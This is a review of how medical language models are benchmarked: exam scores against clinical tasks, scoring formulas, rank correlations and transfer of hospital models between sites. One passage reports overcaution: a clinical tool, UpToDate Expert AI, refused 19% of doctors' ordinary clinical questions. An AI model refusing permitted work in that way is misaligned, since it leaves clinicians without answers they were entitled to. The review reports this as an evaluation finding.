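The 11 models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored 17.8% to 32.9% under the new formula. Most of this gap, which Zheng and colleagues present as their central finding, follows from the formula's arithmetic. An answer that meets 15 of the 30 criteria is well past the threshold but scores 6/21, or 29%. GPT-5.2 met 15.6 criteria on average, which would give a score of about 32% if every answer had passed the threshold. It scored 32.9%, so the gap isn't evidence that many answers fell below the threshold.

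The formula can also give a higher score for uneven performance. A model that meets 15 criteria in each of two cases averages 29%, while one that meets 26 in the first and only four in the second averages 40%, despite almost completely failing the second patient.

The individual cases are better evidence. In 160 of them, no model met ten criteria. One of these concerns a cancer patient whose immunotherapy may have inflamed the lungs, a dangerous side effect. The models met about eight of the 30 criteria on average, but all of them left out the specialised tests and the steps to manage the drug's toxicity. Across the benchmark, models met 60% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 39% of those about the medical content of the particular case, so an average over both kinds overstates the quality of the medical content.

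A threshold can still let an answer pass when it meets 20 criteria but misses the one that would have saved the patient. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't account for how severe an error is. HealthBench's points do reflect importance, but enough points for minor criteria can offset a serious fault. Evaluators could easily make a few criteria compulsory, or report separately how often models meet the most important ones.

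### Three leading models on five difficult cases

In July 2026, Ismail and colleagues reported results by the importance of each criterion. Practising clinicians wrote five difficult cases with a total of 184 criteria, each weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered once, without tools or web access, and clinicians decided which criteria they had met. A model's score is the weight of the criteria it met as a share of the total weight.

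| Case | Criteria | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest during brain surgery | 62 | 49% | 37% | 29% |
| Poisoning by a heart drug, digoxin | 25 | 64% | 46% | 60% |
| Kidney injury with salicylate poisoning | 25 | 65% | 45% | 47% |
| Burst aortic aneurysm, no vascular surgeon on site | 30 | 45% | 57% | 42% |
| Pre-eclampsia with severe asthma and twins | 42 | 12% | 7% | 7% |
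| Average | | 47% | 38% | 37% |

Claude came first in four of the five cases, but that is weak evidence that it is the best of the three models. If all three were equally good, one of them would still come first in at least four cases about 14% of the time. Claude's average lead over GPT is 9 points, but the differences between cases are so large that the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 25. Ismail and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

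The scores are low partly because the test includes only cases on which the three models averaged below 60%. A hospital therefore can't use the results to estimate how often these models fail in ordinary work.

Their main finding, which they call an inversion of clinical priority, is that the models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. However, there were only ten trivial criteria, and the models did no better on criteria of middling importance than on critical ones, meeting 27% to 45% at weight 3 and 24% to 38% at weight 4. The gap therefore seems to come from a few easy items rather than a steady fall in performance as importance rises. All three models also met seven of the eight instruction-following criteria, but eight criteria are far too few to support the claim that instruction-following is "solved".

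Of the 108 critical criteria, 55 (51%) were not met by any model. The pre-eclampsia case accounts for 33 of those 55, and without it the share falls to 22 of 70 (31%). Criteria within a case also depend on one another, because a model that misjudges the patient at the start will probably miss the later criteria that follow from that judgement. The five cases are therefore closer to five independent observations than to 184.

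One of the missed criteria in that case concerns labetalol, a drug that lowers blood pressure but can narrow the airways. The clinicians wanted the models to weigh the benefit against the severity of the asthma, but the models called the drug contraindicated and got no credit. Some doctors might accept that warning as the safer answer. The study records only one final verdict per criterion, so it can't show how many would.

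Five cases can show that a particular failure occurs. In the kidney case, the patient was taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a diuretic and losartan, a combination known to damage the kidneys. No model identified this combination as the cause or explained that the injured kidneys would clear the salicylate more slowly. A hospital that wants to use one of these models to review medicines can now test for this weakness, but it would need many more cases to find out how common the weakness is.

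## Exam questions and clinical tasks given to the same models

A hospital comparing models will find an exam score for nearly all of them, and often little else. The scores are useful if models that rank high on exam questions also rank high on clinical work. Exam scores could separate weak models from strong ones but still rank the strong ones wrongly, so the two uses need separate evidence. Under *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, developers should show that scores correspond to performance in clinical use. An easier check is to give the same models exam questions and realistic tasks, then compare the rankings.

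### A list of 121 medical tasks

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* begins with a list of medical tasks a model might do. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, drew 98 tasks from a review of earlier evaluations and sorted them with a clinician's help into 21 subcategories and five categories. When 29 clinicians from 14 specialties assigned each subcategory to a category, their choices matched the researchers' 96.7% of the time. The clinicians rated the list's completeness 4.21 out of 5 on average and made 107 comments, and the researchers expanded the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

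The clinicians' answers are good evidence that the categories make sense to clinicians, but they don't show how often each task comes up or whether a particular benchmark measures it well. MedHELM has 37 benchmarks for 121 tasks, which leaves many tasks without a test of their own, and 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark. Nineteen of the benchmarks already existed, including MedQA and MedAlign. The team made five more from medical datasets that nobody had used to test models, and built 13 new ones, 12 of them from patient records.

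| Category | Example of a task | Benchmarks | Scores of the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | Draft a reply to a patient's message | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | Write a discharge summary | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | Check for drug interactions | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | Check whether patients are eligible for a trial | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
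| Administration and workflow | Assign billing codes | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

Models seem to be best at writing and worst at administrative work, but MedHELM also marked the two differently. Its panel of model graders rated the notes partly for clarity, so a fluent note with one wrong dose could still score well. A program marked the administrative answers against a key. Scores also varied widely within a category. In administration, the models scored between 0.78 and 0.91 on a test about clinic referrals, but no higher than 0.35 on billing codes.

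To check the panel, 20 clinicians rated 56 of the same answers. The panel's intraclass correlation with the clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between the clinicians and 0.44 for BERTScore, a simpler automatic measure. The MedHELM team presents the panel's result as a success, but 56 answers are too few to distinguish these three figures. The check covered only two of the 13 free-text benchmarks.

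### MedQA and the rest of MedHELM

MedHELM's 37 benchmarks include MedQA, so its results show how well MedQA scores predict scores on the other 36. A model's win rate, given below, is the share of its comparisons with the other eight models, across all 37 benchmarks, in which it scored higher. The nine win rates average 50%, so ties made almost no difference.

| Model | MedQA | MedAlign | Win rate, all benchmarks |
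|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.92 | 0.75 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.71 | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.86 | 0.82 | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.86 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.68 | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.72 | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.67 | 37% |

The same four models form the bottom half by both MedQA score and win rate. This agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks, because MedQA and three similar exams count towards the win rate, and only one percentage point on MedQA separates Gemini 2.0 Flash from the three models above it.

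Among the top five models, MedQA scores are a poor guide to performance on clinical tasks. GPT-4o had the second-highest exam score but the lowest win rate. On MedAlign, where models answer clinicians' instructions about patient records, the two models with the best exam scores, o3-mini and GPT-4o, did worse than the other three.

MedHELM also compares its ranking with general leaderboards. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile in the general ranking to the 44th in MedHELM's, which the researchers call a concerning degradation. The 44th percentile is sixth place out of nine. The general ranking must have covered a different set of models, since no place among nine gives a percentile of 86. If that set included a larger share of weak models, Gemini's percentile would have fallen even if it were as good at medicine as at everything else.

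### Two rankings from Medmarks

Warner and colleagues released Medmarks, a suite of 30 publicly available benchmarks, in May 2026. Nineteen have answers that a program can check. Most of these are multiple-choice exams, but some test medical calculations or finding facts in long patient histories. The other 11 are open-ended and mostly graded by models. They include HealthBench and tasks such as writing a note from a conversation or questioning a simulated patient. The team ran 61 models on the checkable benchmarks and 12 of them on all 30. It ranked the models by win rate, counting a tie as half a win and giving larger benchmarks somewhat more weight.

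| Model | Rank, checkable part | Rank, open-ended part | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| GLM 4.7 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Baichuan M3 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen3 30B | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Baichuan M2 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 11 | 10 | 1 |
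| Qwen3 8B | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho), summarises how closely two rankings agree. With d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Here the squared differences in rank add up to 130, so ρ = 1 − 780/1,716, or about 0.55. That is moderate agreement, but with only twelve models the 95% interval is wide, from about zero to 0.85.

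Most of the agreement comes from the four models that ranked lowest on the checkable part, which came seventh, tenth, eleventh and twelfth on the open-ended part. Among the other eight, ranked again from 1 to 8, ρ is −0.14, so a higher place on the checkable part did not predict a higher place on the open-ended part. Some of this drop is expected, because chance affects the order more when models have similar scores. Eight models are also too few to rule out a moderate positive correlation.

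The graders may have contributed to the disagreement. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini graded nearly all the open-ended benchmarks, usually alongside a second model from Google or xAI. The three OpenAI models in the top eight came first, second and fourth. If GPT-5 mini is biased towards answers from OpenAI models, that would have lowered the other models' rankings. Warner and colleagues chose the graders through blind comparisons by people, but those people judged the quality of the grading, not whether it favoured one company.

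Exam rankings are also unstable. When the team shuffled the order of the answer options in a set of 100 difficult questions, Grok 4's best and worst scores differed by 11 percentage points, compared with only two across repeated runs with the order unchanged.

Baichuan M3, a medical model made from Qwen3 235B, had a slightly lower win rate than its base model on the checkable part (59.8% against 60.3%) but a higher one on the open-ended part (56.8% against 51.6%). A buyer who looked only at exams would miss this improvement. MedGemma showed the reverse pattern, gaining on MedQA and losing on HealthBench, so exam results can either understate or overstate the value of medical training. Baichuan M3 also seems to have lost the ability to use a calculator when given one, possibly because of its training.

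### Exam material as a clinical encounter

Medical schools test clinical skills as well as setting written exams. In the clinical-skills part of the USMLE, a student read a few facts on the door, questioned an actor playing the patient, examined the actor, explained what might be wrong and wrote a note. In *MedQA-CS*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned 44 practice cases for this exam into 1,667 written tasks in four sections.

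One case is a 46-year-old man with chest pain. In the information-gathering section, the model is given the conversation so far and writes the next question. It gets the point if the question matches one in a prepared list and doesn't repeat an earlier one. It then lists the parts of the body it would examine, with reasons, and loses marks for unnecessary examinations. In the closure section, it writes a plain-language explanation of the possible causes for the patient and responds to "Is this a heart attack? Am I going to die?" Finally, it lists likely diagnoses with the findings that support each.

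GPT-4 graded the answers. Its scores correlated strongly with experts' scores for information gathering (0.90) and physical examination (0.92), less strongly for diagnosis (0.78) and weakly for closure (0.47), where there is no single right thing to say to the patient.

| Model | Information gathering | Physical examination | Closure | Diagnosis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 49 | 78 | 51 | 62 |
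| Claude 3 Opus | 61 | 50 | 83 | 54 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 52 | 78 | 55 | 62 |
| Qwen2-72B | 43 | 52 | 86 | 47 | 57 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23 | 60 | 77 | 41 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39 | 43 | 67 | 45 | 48 |

Yao and colleagues contrast these averages with the scores above 90 that leading models get on MedQA, and conclude that models know medicine better than they can practise it. However, the two scores have different units, and a 62 here doesn't mean that 62% of the answers were right. A sensible question scores nothing if it isn't on the list. No medical students took the written version, so nobody knows whether 62 would be a poor result for a person.

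The average scores separate GPT-3.5 from the leading models, as an exam would, but the top three are within half a point of one another. A different model came first in each section. The small GLM-4-9B did best on the physical examination but very badly at asking questions, so a clinic can't use the averages to choose a model for taking histories.

The medical models were worse than their base models at asking questions. On information gathering, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 24, against 38 for Llama 3 70B, and BioMistral-7B scored 15, against 23 for Mistral 7B. In Jeong and colleagues' comparison on exam questions, neither medical model had lost to its base model on any test. Yao and colleagues attributed the lower scores to catastrophic forgetting of how to follow instructions. However, BioMistral did better than Mistral on diagnosis, the section closest to an ordinary exam question.

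The test still differs from a real encounter. It doesn't check whether a model that writes "listen to the heart" could interpret what a doctor hears. The model also continues a conversation that someone else has written, so a bad question early on doesn't reduce the information it has later.

### Clinical tools and general models at NYU

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared two products made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models (TechTarget, *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*). Each system answered 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items and 100 questions that doctors at NYU had asked a GPT model in their daily work.

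Twelve US physicians rated the answers to the doctors' questions without knowing which system had written them, according to Dennstädt in *Medicine*. They scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4. They made 1,800 ratings, or three per answer. The test also included Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
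|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models beat both clinical tools on all three tests. MedQA ranked the five systems that took every test in the same order as the physicians did. Five systems can be ordered in 120 ways, so two unrelated rankings would be unlikely to match exactly.

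The three evaluations differed in the size of the gaps between models. The physicians rated the three general models almost equally and put the clinical tools well below them. On MedQA, Claude got only three more of the 500 questions right than OpenEvidence, and 20 fewer than GPT-5.2. Based on the exam scores alone, Claude would have been grouped with the clinical tools. On HealthBench, the gap fell between Claude and OpenEvidence, as it did in the physicians' ratings, but the clear leader was GPT-5.2, which the physicians rated slightly below Gemini.

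Refusals probably account for part of UpToDate's deficit in the physicians' ratings. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, while the general models refused between 1% and 3%. If the raters had given every refusal the lowest possible score, the answers it did give would have averaged about 3.7, as good as Gemini's. That assumption is extreme, since a refusal is at least safe. TechTarget also reports that the general models did better on most individual questions, not just on average. Refusals are less likely to explain OpenEvidence's deficit, because UpToDate refused far more often than any other system.

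The choice of questions may also have favoured the general models. Doctors had typed these questions into a GPT model, so they thought them suitable for a general chatbot. A doctor who wanted the latest guideline on a rare disease might have gone to UpToDate instead. The physicians found no significant difference in safety between the systems, although they often commented that answers from OpenEvidence and Google had omissions that could affect safety.

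### Opposite results from other clinical tasks

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, reached the opposite conclusion about clinical tools. They started with 100 cases in which Stanford doctors had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. An automatic grader checked which of these actions each system recommended or left out.

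In tests by Wu and colleagues, four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering had the lowest rates of potentially severe errors. Across individual models, the rate ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, which gives an advantage to systems that spell out every step. A prompt that asked for complete advice improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse, but the clinical tools stayed ahead with every prompt tested.

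The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Physicians at NYU judged the overall quality of an answer, including whether it was easy to follow, while systems in NOHARM scored better if they covered every important action. A tool that gives thorough but tiresome advice could do well in NOHARM and badly in the NYU study. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites another study, in which graders from the relevant specialty assessed answers to doctors' real questions and a clinical tool came first.

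### The order of the leading models

Exam questions still distinguish between models that differ greatly in ability. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 questions from MedQA and three similar sets. As expected, two open models scored higher than smaller models from the same companies and lower than those companies' closed flagships. But the confidence intervals of the four leading models, Qwen 3.7 Plus, GPT-5.6 Luna and two versions of DeepSeek V4, overlapped on every set. A question-by-question comparison might still show a difference, but only a small one.

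Harder questions would solve the problem of saturation by separating the top models' scores again. The models in Medmarks averaged only 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with about ten options each. But the new ranking would still be based on skill at exam questions.

Zhao and colleagues gave ten models three kinds of task in Chinese. In 319 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines, every model got between 311 and 318 right, so the scores were too close to rank the models. In 852 written scenarios, the model had all the facts it needed and a clear question, such as how to classify a patient's disease. In 365 others, it received a real laboratory report, including irrelevant results, and had to work out what the problem was. Scores on these two open-ended parts are the share of available points, and an answer with a serious safety error earned none.

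| Model | Written scenarios | Rank | Laboratory reports | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 0.658 | 1 | 0.374 | 2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 0.453 | 2 | 0.252 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.448 | 3 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.442 | 4 | 0.345 | 3 |
| OpenEvidence | 0.363 | 7 | 0.447 | 1 |

The models earned 77% of the points for spotting the relevant laboratory results but only 17% of those for matching the results to evidence, so their low scores don't mean that they misread most of the reports. An answer had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, to earn the evidence points. The prompt didn't ask for a source, so a model could reach the right conclusion and still lose these points. No physicians took the test, and they might have scored low too.

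The rank correlation between the scenarios and the laboratory reports was 0.19 across the ten models, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.73. Ten models are too few to show how closely the two rankings agree. But OpenEvidence came seventh on one task and first on the other, and Qwen3.8-Max went from third to ninth. If the best model depends this much on the task, no exam could rank the leading models correctly for both.

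## Hospital models tested at other hospitals

A model's score can vary between hospitals as well as between tasks. MedAlign's records and clinicians all came from one medical centre, so its results cannot show how much scores vary between hospitals. Most studies covering several hospitals test prediction or classification, such as whether a patient will be readmitted within a month. Hospitals routinely record these outcomes, and a program can mark the answers.

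### Why scores change between hospitals

Hospitals treat different patients. *PORTER* (2026) covers records from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and from MIMIC, a research database drawn from one Boston hospital. At the children's hospital, 17.1% of admissions were followed by another within 30 days, and mortality was 0.6%. In the Boston records, the figures were 5.4% and 3.0%. A model that learned these rates at one hospital would start from the wrong rates at the other.

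Hospitals also write notes differently. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, 2025) wanted to test their model Lang1 on admission notes from MIMIC, but the database had no such category. They searched note descriptions for "admission", gave doctors' notes priority over nurses', and dropped any note written more than 120 hours after the patient arrived. Some of the remaining notes may therefore describe several days of hospital care.

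Databases often record diagnoses as billing codes, and a hospital that codes thoroughly will seem to have sicker patients than one that doesn't. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) transfers models trained on Taiwanese insurance records to US hospital data, which required translating the codes into one vocabulary and applying the same outcome definitions in both countries. Coding systems and documentation styles also change within a hospital. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) compares two sets of records from the Boston hospital that differ in both. Some conventional text classifiers did much worse on the older set, even after being retrained on it.

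Even a simple outcome depends on how a hospital records it. A hospital often knows only about readmissions to its own wards, so a patient readmitted elsewhere is recorded as not readmitted. In the Lang1 study, a claim counts as denied if the insurer refused it at first, even if the insurer paid after an appeal. A hospital that keeps only the final decision would label the same claim as paid.

### What AUROC measures

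Most of these studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counted as half.

Suppose a model scores five discharged patients on their risk of returning to hospital. The two who later return have scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and the three who stay well have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each returning patient with each well patient gives six pairs. The 0.7 is higher than all three well patients' scores, and the 0.3 is higher than two of them. The model therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores would give about 50%, and a figure well below that means the model tends to score well patients higher than returning ones.

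AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 83% if the model halved all five. Researchers therefore also check calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual rates, so zero is ideal. A model used at a new hospital with half the readmission rate can keep its AUROC but give doctors misleading risks.

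### Another site is not always an outside site

External validation requires testing a model at an institution that supplied none of its training data. If four hospitals in one system all supply training notes, scoring the model separately at each can reveal poor performance at one hospital that the average hides, but it doesn't show how the model would do elsewhere. Leaving one of the four out of training would be a stricter test, but still not a demanding one, because hospitals in a system often share record software, note templates and billing rules.

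Many researchers instead test a model on notes from a later period than its training data. This detects changes over time, but *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) says it does not replace external validation.

### ClinicLLM at four New York hospitals

*Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined ClinicLLM, which estimates from a patient's admission note whether the patient will return within 30 days of discharge. It uses the weights of NYUTron, a model introduced in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* to make five hospital predictions. ClinicLLM has 109 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It accepts only 512 tokens of a note and outputs a probability rather than text.

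The model was pre-trained on 7.2 million notes from the hospital system. Rahman and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about 162,000 admission notes from four hospitals, each labelled with whether the patient came back. Its AUROC was 76.9% on other notes from the same years and 73.6% on notes about new patients from the second half of 2021. The results below come from the later notes unless stated otherwise.

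AUROC was 74.6% at Hospital 1, 73.0% at Hospital 2, 69.9% at Hospital 3 and 51.2% at Hospital 4, where the model was barely better than chance. Hospitals 3 and 4 supplied only 4,502 and 3,451 training notes, against 102,275 from Hospital 1. The shortage of notes can't fully explain the failure at Hospital 4, because the model scored 70.9% there on notes from the training period. Hospital 3, with nearly as few notes, fell only from 71.2% to 69.9%. Something about Hospital 4's patients or records probably changed in 2021.

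Unfamiliar wording doesn't seem to be why the model was worse at predicting which of Hospital 4's patients would return. Rahman and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and it was close to 3.0 on the later notes from all four hospitals.

Rahman and colleagues also tuned the model on equal numbers of notes from Hospitals 1 and 2. Performance rose fastest between 100 and 1,000 notes and more slowly after 10,000, but it remained higher for Hospital 1 when the number of notes was equal.

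### Which patients the model ranked badly

| Group | Share who returned within 30 days | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 8.5% | 80.8% |
| Over 60 | 20.0% | 64.8% |
| Fewest chronic illnesses (lowest of four levels) | 9.4% | 74.8% |
| Most chronic illnesses (highest level) | 33.0% | 58.1% |
| Private insurance | 11.2% | 76.4% |
| Government insurance | 20.3% | 65.2% |
| White | 14.4% | 72.7% |
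| Black | 15.8% | 71.7% |

About half of the training notes were about patients over 60, so the model did not lack examples of them. The weak results for older patients, very ill patients and those with government insurance may largely be one finding, because US government insurance includes Medicare, which covers people aged 65 and over.

Part of the fall also comes from how AUROC is calculated. Across all patients, a model gains AUROC by ranking a frail 85-year-old above a healthy 25-year-old. Those easy pairs disappear when all the patients are old and ill. A low AUROC in this group is still a problem for a hospital deciding which older patients need extra support, but it doesn't prove that the model learned less about them.

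The model also did worst with the sickest patients on another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, when compared with chance. Random scores would give an area roughly equal to the share of patients in a group who are readmitted. The sickest group's result, 43%, is about 1.3 times that share, and the healthiest group's, 24%, is 2.6 times. Rahman and colleagues instead suggest, because 43% is higher than 24%, that the model was comparatively good at finding true readmissions among the sickest patients.

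The one-point gap between Black and white patients could easily be due to chance, although Rahman and colleagues list Black patients among the groups with poorer results.

They also name age, number of chronic illnesses and note length as the three leading factors in how well the model generalises. The evidence is indirect. They grouped similar notes into four clusters and used a decision tree to find which features distinguished the clusters, not which features distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones. The table above supports age and illness as factors, but the case for note length rests mainly on the tree.

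### Three remedies compared

Rahman and colleagues tried to improve the results by changing the notes used for fine-tuning.

- Local tuning made a separate model for each hospital from that hospital's notes alone.
- For the two small hospitals, they tried adding similar notes from the other hospitals. A note qualified if it was about as similar as two notes about the same patient usually are. This raised the training sets to more than 100,000 notes each.
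- Cluster tuning made a separate model for each of the four kinds of note, whichever hospital the note came from.

| Hospital | One model for all | Local tuning | Similar notes added | Cluster tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 74.0% | not tried | 70.0% |
| 2 | 73.0% | 73.2% | not tried | 66.5% |
| 3 | 69.9% | 71.6% | 67.9% | 70.3% |
| 4 | 51.2% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 50.5% |

Local tuning did best overall. Rahman and colleagues report that it improved results by 0.25% to 11.74%, but these are proportional changes and cover only the three hospitals that improved. In percentage points, those hospitals gained 0.2, 1.7 and 6.0, and Hospital 1 lost 0.7. Hospital 4 gained the most, but its model was still too weak to use. If Hospital 4 supplied the same share of the later notes as of the training notes, its test had only about 440 notes and 63 readmissions, which gives its AUROC a margin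 of error of about 8 points either way.

Local tuning improved calibration more than AUROC, cutting the calibration error from 0.27 to 0.08 at Hospital 3 and from 0.42 to 0.22 at Hospital 4. A ward that acts only when the predicted risk passes a threshold would benefit more from this better calibration than from a two-point rise in AUROC.

Adding similar notes raised AUROC on notes from the training period by about four points at both small hospitals, to 75.1% and 74.8%, but it made performance worse at both on the later notes. A team that tested only on notes from the same years would have chosen a method that gave worse predictions for later patients.

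### Lang1 and the five ReMedE tasks

Jiang and colleagues trained Lang1 from scratch in three sizes, with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They combined 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone notes, written between 2003 and 2023, with 627 billion tokens of web text, and in most versions drew equally on the two sources. Training the 1-billion version took about 30 days on 64 high-end processors and cost roughly $180,000.

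They also built ReMedE, a set of five prediction tasks drawn from 668,331 notes. Each task is a multiple-choice question about a note, such as whether the patient will die during the stay. The main test uses notes from 2024, which is later than all the training data. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's AUROC before and after tuning on each task.

| Task | What the model predicts | Before tuning | After tuning |
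|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Return within 30 days of discharge | 48% | 77% |
| Mortality | Death during the stay | 56% | 96% |
| Length of stay | One of four ranges, from 0–2 days to more than 5 | 55% | 77% |
| Chronic illness | One of five ranges on a standard score | 54% | 90% |
| Insurance denial | Whether the insurer at first refuses the claim | 43% | 87% |

During pre-training on 80 billion tokens of the same hospitals' notes, the model's scores on reading-comprehension tests rose steadily, but its predictions stayed close to chance. General instruction tuning didn't help either. Predicting the next word of a discharge note evidently doesn't teach a model which patients will return to hospital, so it has to learn that from labelled cases.

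Pre-training on hospital notes did help the model learn more from the same number of labelled examples. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jiang, Chen and colleagues compare Lang1 with a Llama model that had further training on biomedical text. With only 100 labelled examples, Lang1 scored up to 17.9 points higher. Published biomedical text therefore seems to be a poor substitute for hospital notes on these tasks.

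| Model | Tuned on the tasks? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lang1, 1 billion parameters | Yes | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama, 70 billion | Yes, in part | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | No | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Yes | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 59.5% |

The untuned models had not been trained on NYU outcomes, so the fairest comparison is with the tuned ones. That comparison is still uneven, because Jiang and colleagues adjusted all of Lang1's parameters but tuned the 70-billion-parameter model with a method that needs less memory. GPT-4o was at a further disadvantage because its probabilities weren't available. The team instead asked it each question ten times and counted the answers, which allows only 11 possible scores. This produces many ties, which pull AUROC towards 50%.

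DeepSeek R1 reached 94.2% on mortality without tuning, close to Lang1's 95.9%. Jiang and colleagues think signs of approaching death in a note resemble the published case reports that general models were trained on. There is no similar published literature on insurers' decisions. The comparison includes no general model newer than GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, so the claim in the paper's title is about models that their developers have since replaced. Lang1's average was also only slightly higher than NYUTron's, although NYUTron has about a tenth as many parameters.

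### From New York to Boston

Jiang and colleagues ran their outside test on MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database that covers intensive-care patients. They tuned two 1-billion-parameter models, Lang1 and the general-purpose Llama 3.2, on either NYU or Boston notes, and tested every tuned version on the Boston data. Only the tests of the NYU-tuned versions count as external validation.

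| Boston test | Lang1, untuned | Lang1, tuned at NYU | Lang1, tuned in Boston | Llama, tuned at NYU | Llama, tuned in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 51.6% | 66.4% | 67.7% | 60.8% | 58.3% |
| Mortality | 44.3% | 83.7% | 85.5% | 83.1% | 77.3% |
| Length of stay | 50.1% | 65.2% | 64.8% | 61.6% | 55.2% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that Lang1 transfers well because, when tested in Boston, versions tuned at NYU did almost as well as versions tuned in Boston, with differences within the margins of error. But the NYU readmission model scored 77% at NYU and 66% in Boston, and the NYU models for mortality and length of stay also scored about 12 points lower in Boston, so the New York results overstate how well the models would work at another hospital.

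Even the model tuned in Boston reached only 67.7%, so most of the fall in score comes from the Boston test being harder. But that model was tuned on about 42,000 examples, while the NYU version was tuned on 362,000. With as many examples, a Boston model might have done better, which would widen the gap between the local and outside models.

Llama did better in Boston after tuning on New York notes than after tuning on local ones. That advantage disappeared when the team cut the NYU readmission set to the size of the Boston one, so the number of examples mattered. For a general model, a large set of notes from elsewhere can help more than a small local set. At Rahman and colleagues' small hospitals, local notes helped more, so a hospital needs to test both options on its own later notes.

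AUROC also doesn't measure whether predicted risks are accurate, which is likely to be a problem here. About 2% of NYU patients in the mortality task died during their stay, compared with 10.6% in Boston. A model whose predicted risks were accurate in New York could rank Boston's patients well and still greatly underestimate how many of them will die.

### A Swiss model on American records

Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, tuned Mistral-24B, a general model, to find six conditions, including diabetes, stroke and high blood pressure, in the records of sleep-clinic patients in Bern. They then ran the tuned model unchanged on 250 discharge summaries from Boston. They scored it by macro-F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for each condition. A high F1 requires both good recall (the model finds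 most of the patients with the condition) and good precision (most of the patients it flags have the condition).

Macro-F1 fell from 0.92 in Bern to 0.88 in Boston, mostly because recall was lower. That is a small drop for a move from German to English and from a sleep clinic to a US hospital. It was small partly because the model had to find conditions that a doctor had usually written down, whereas Lang1 had to predict future events.

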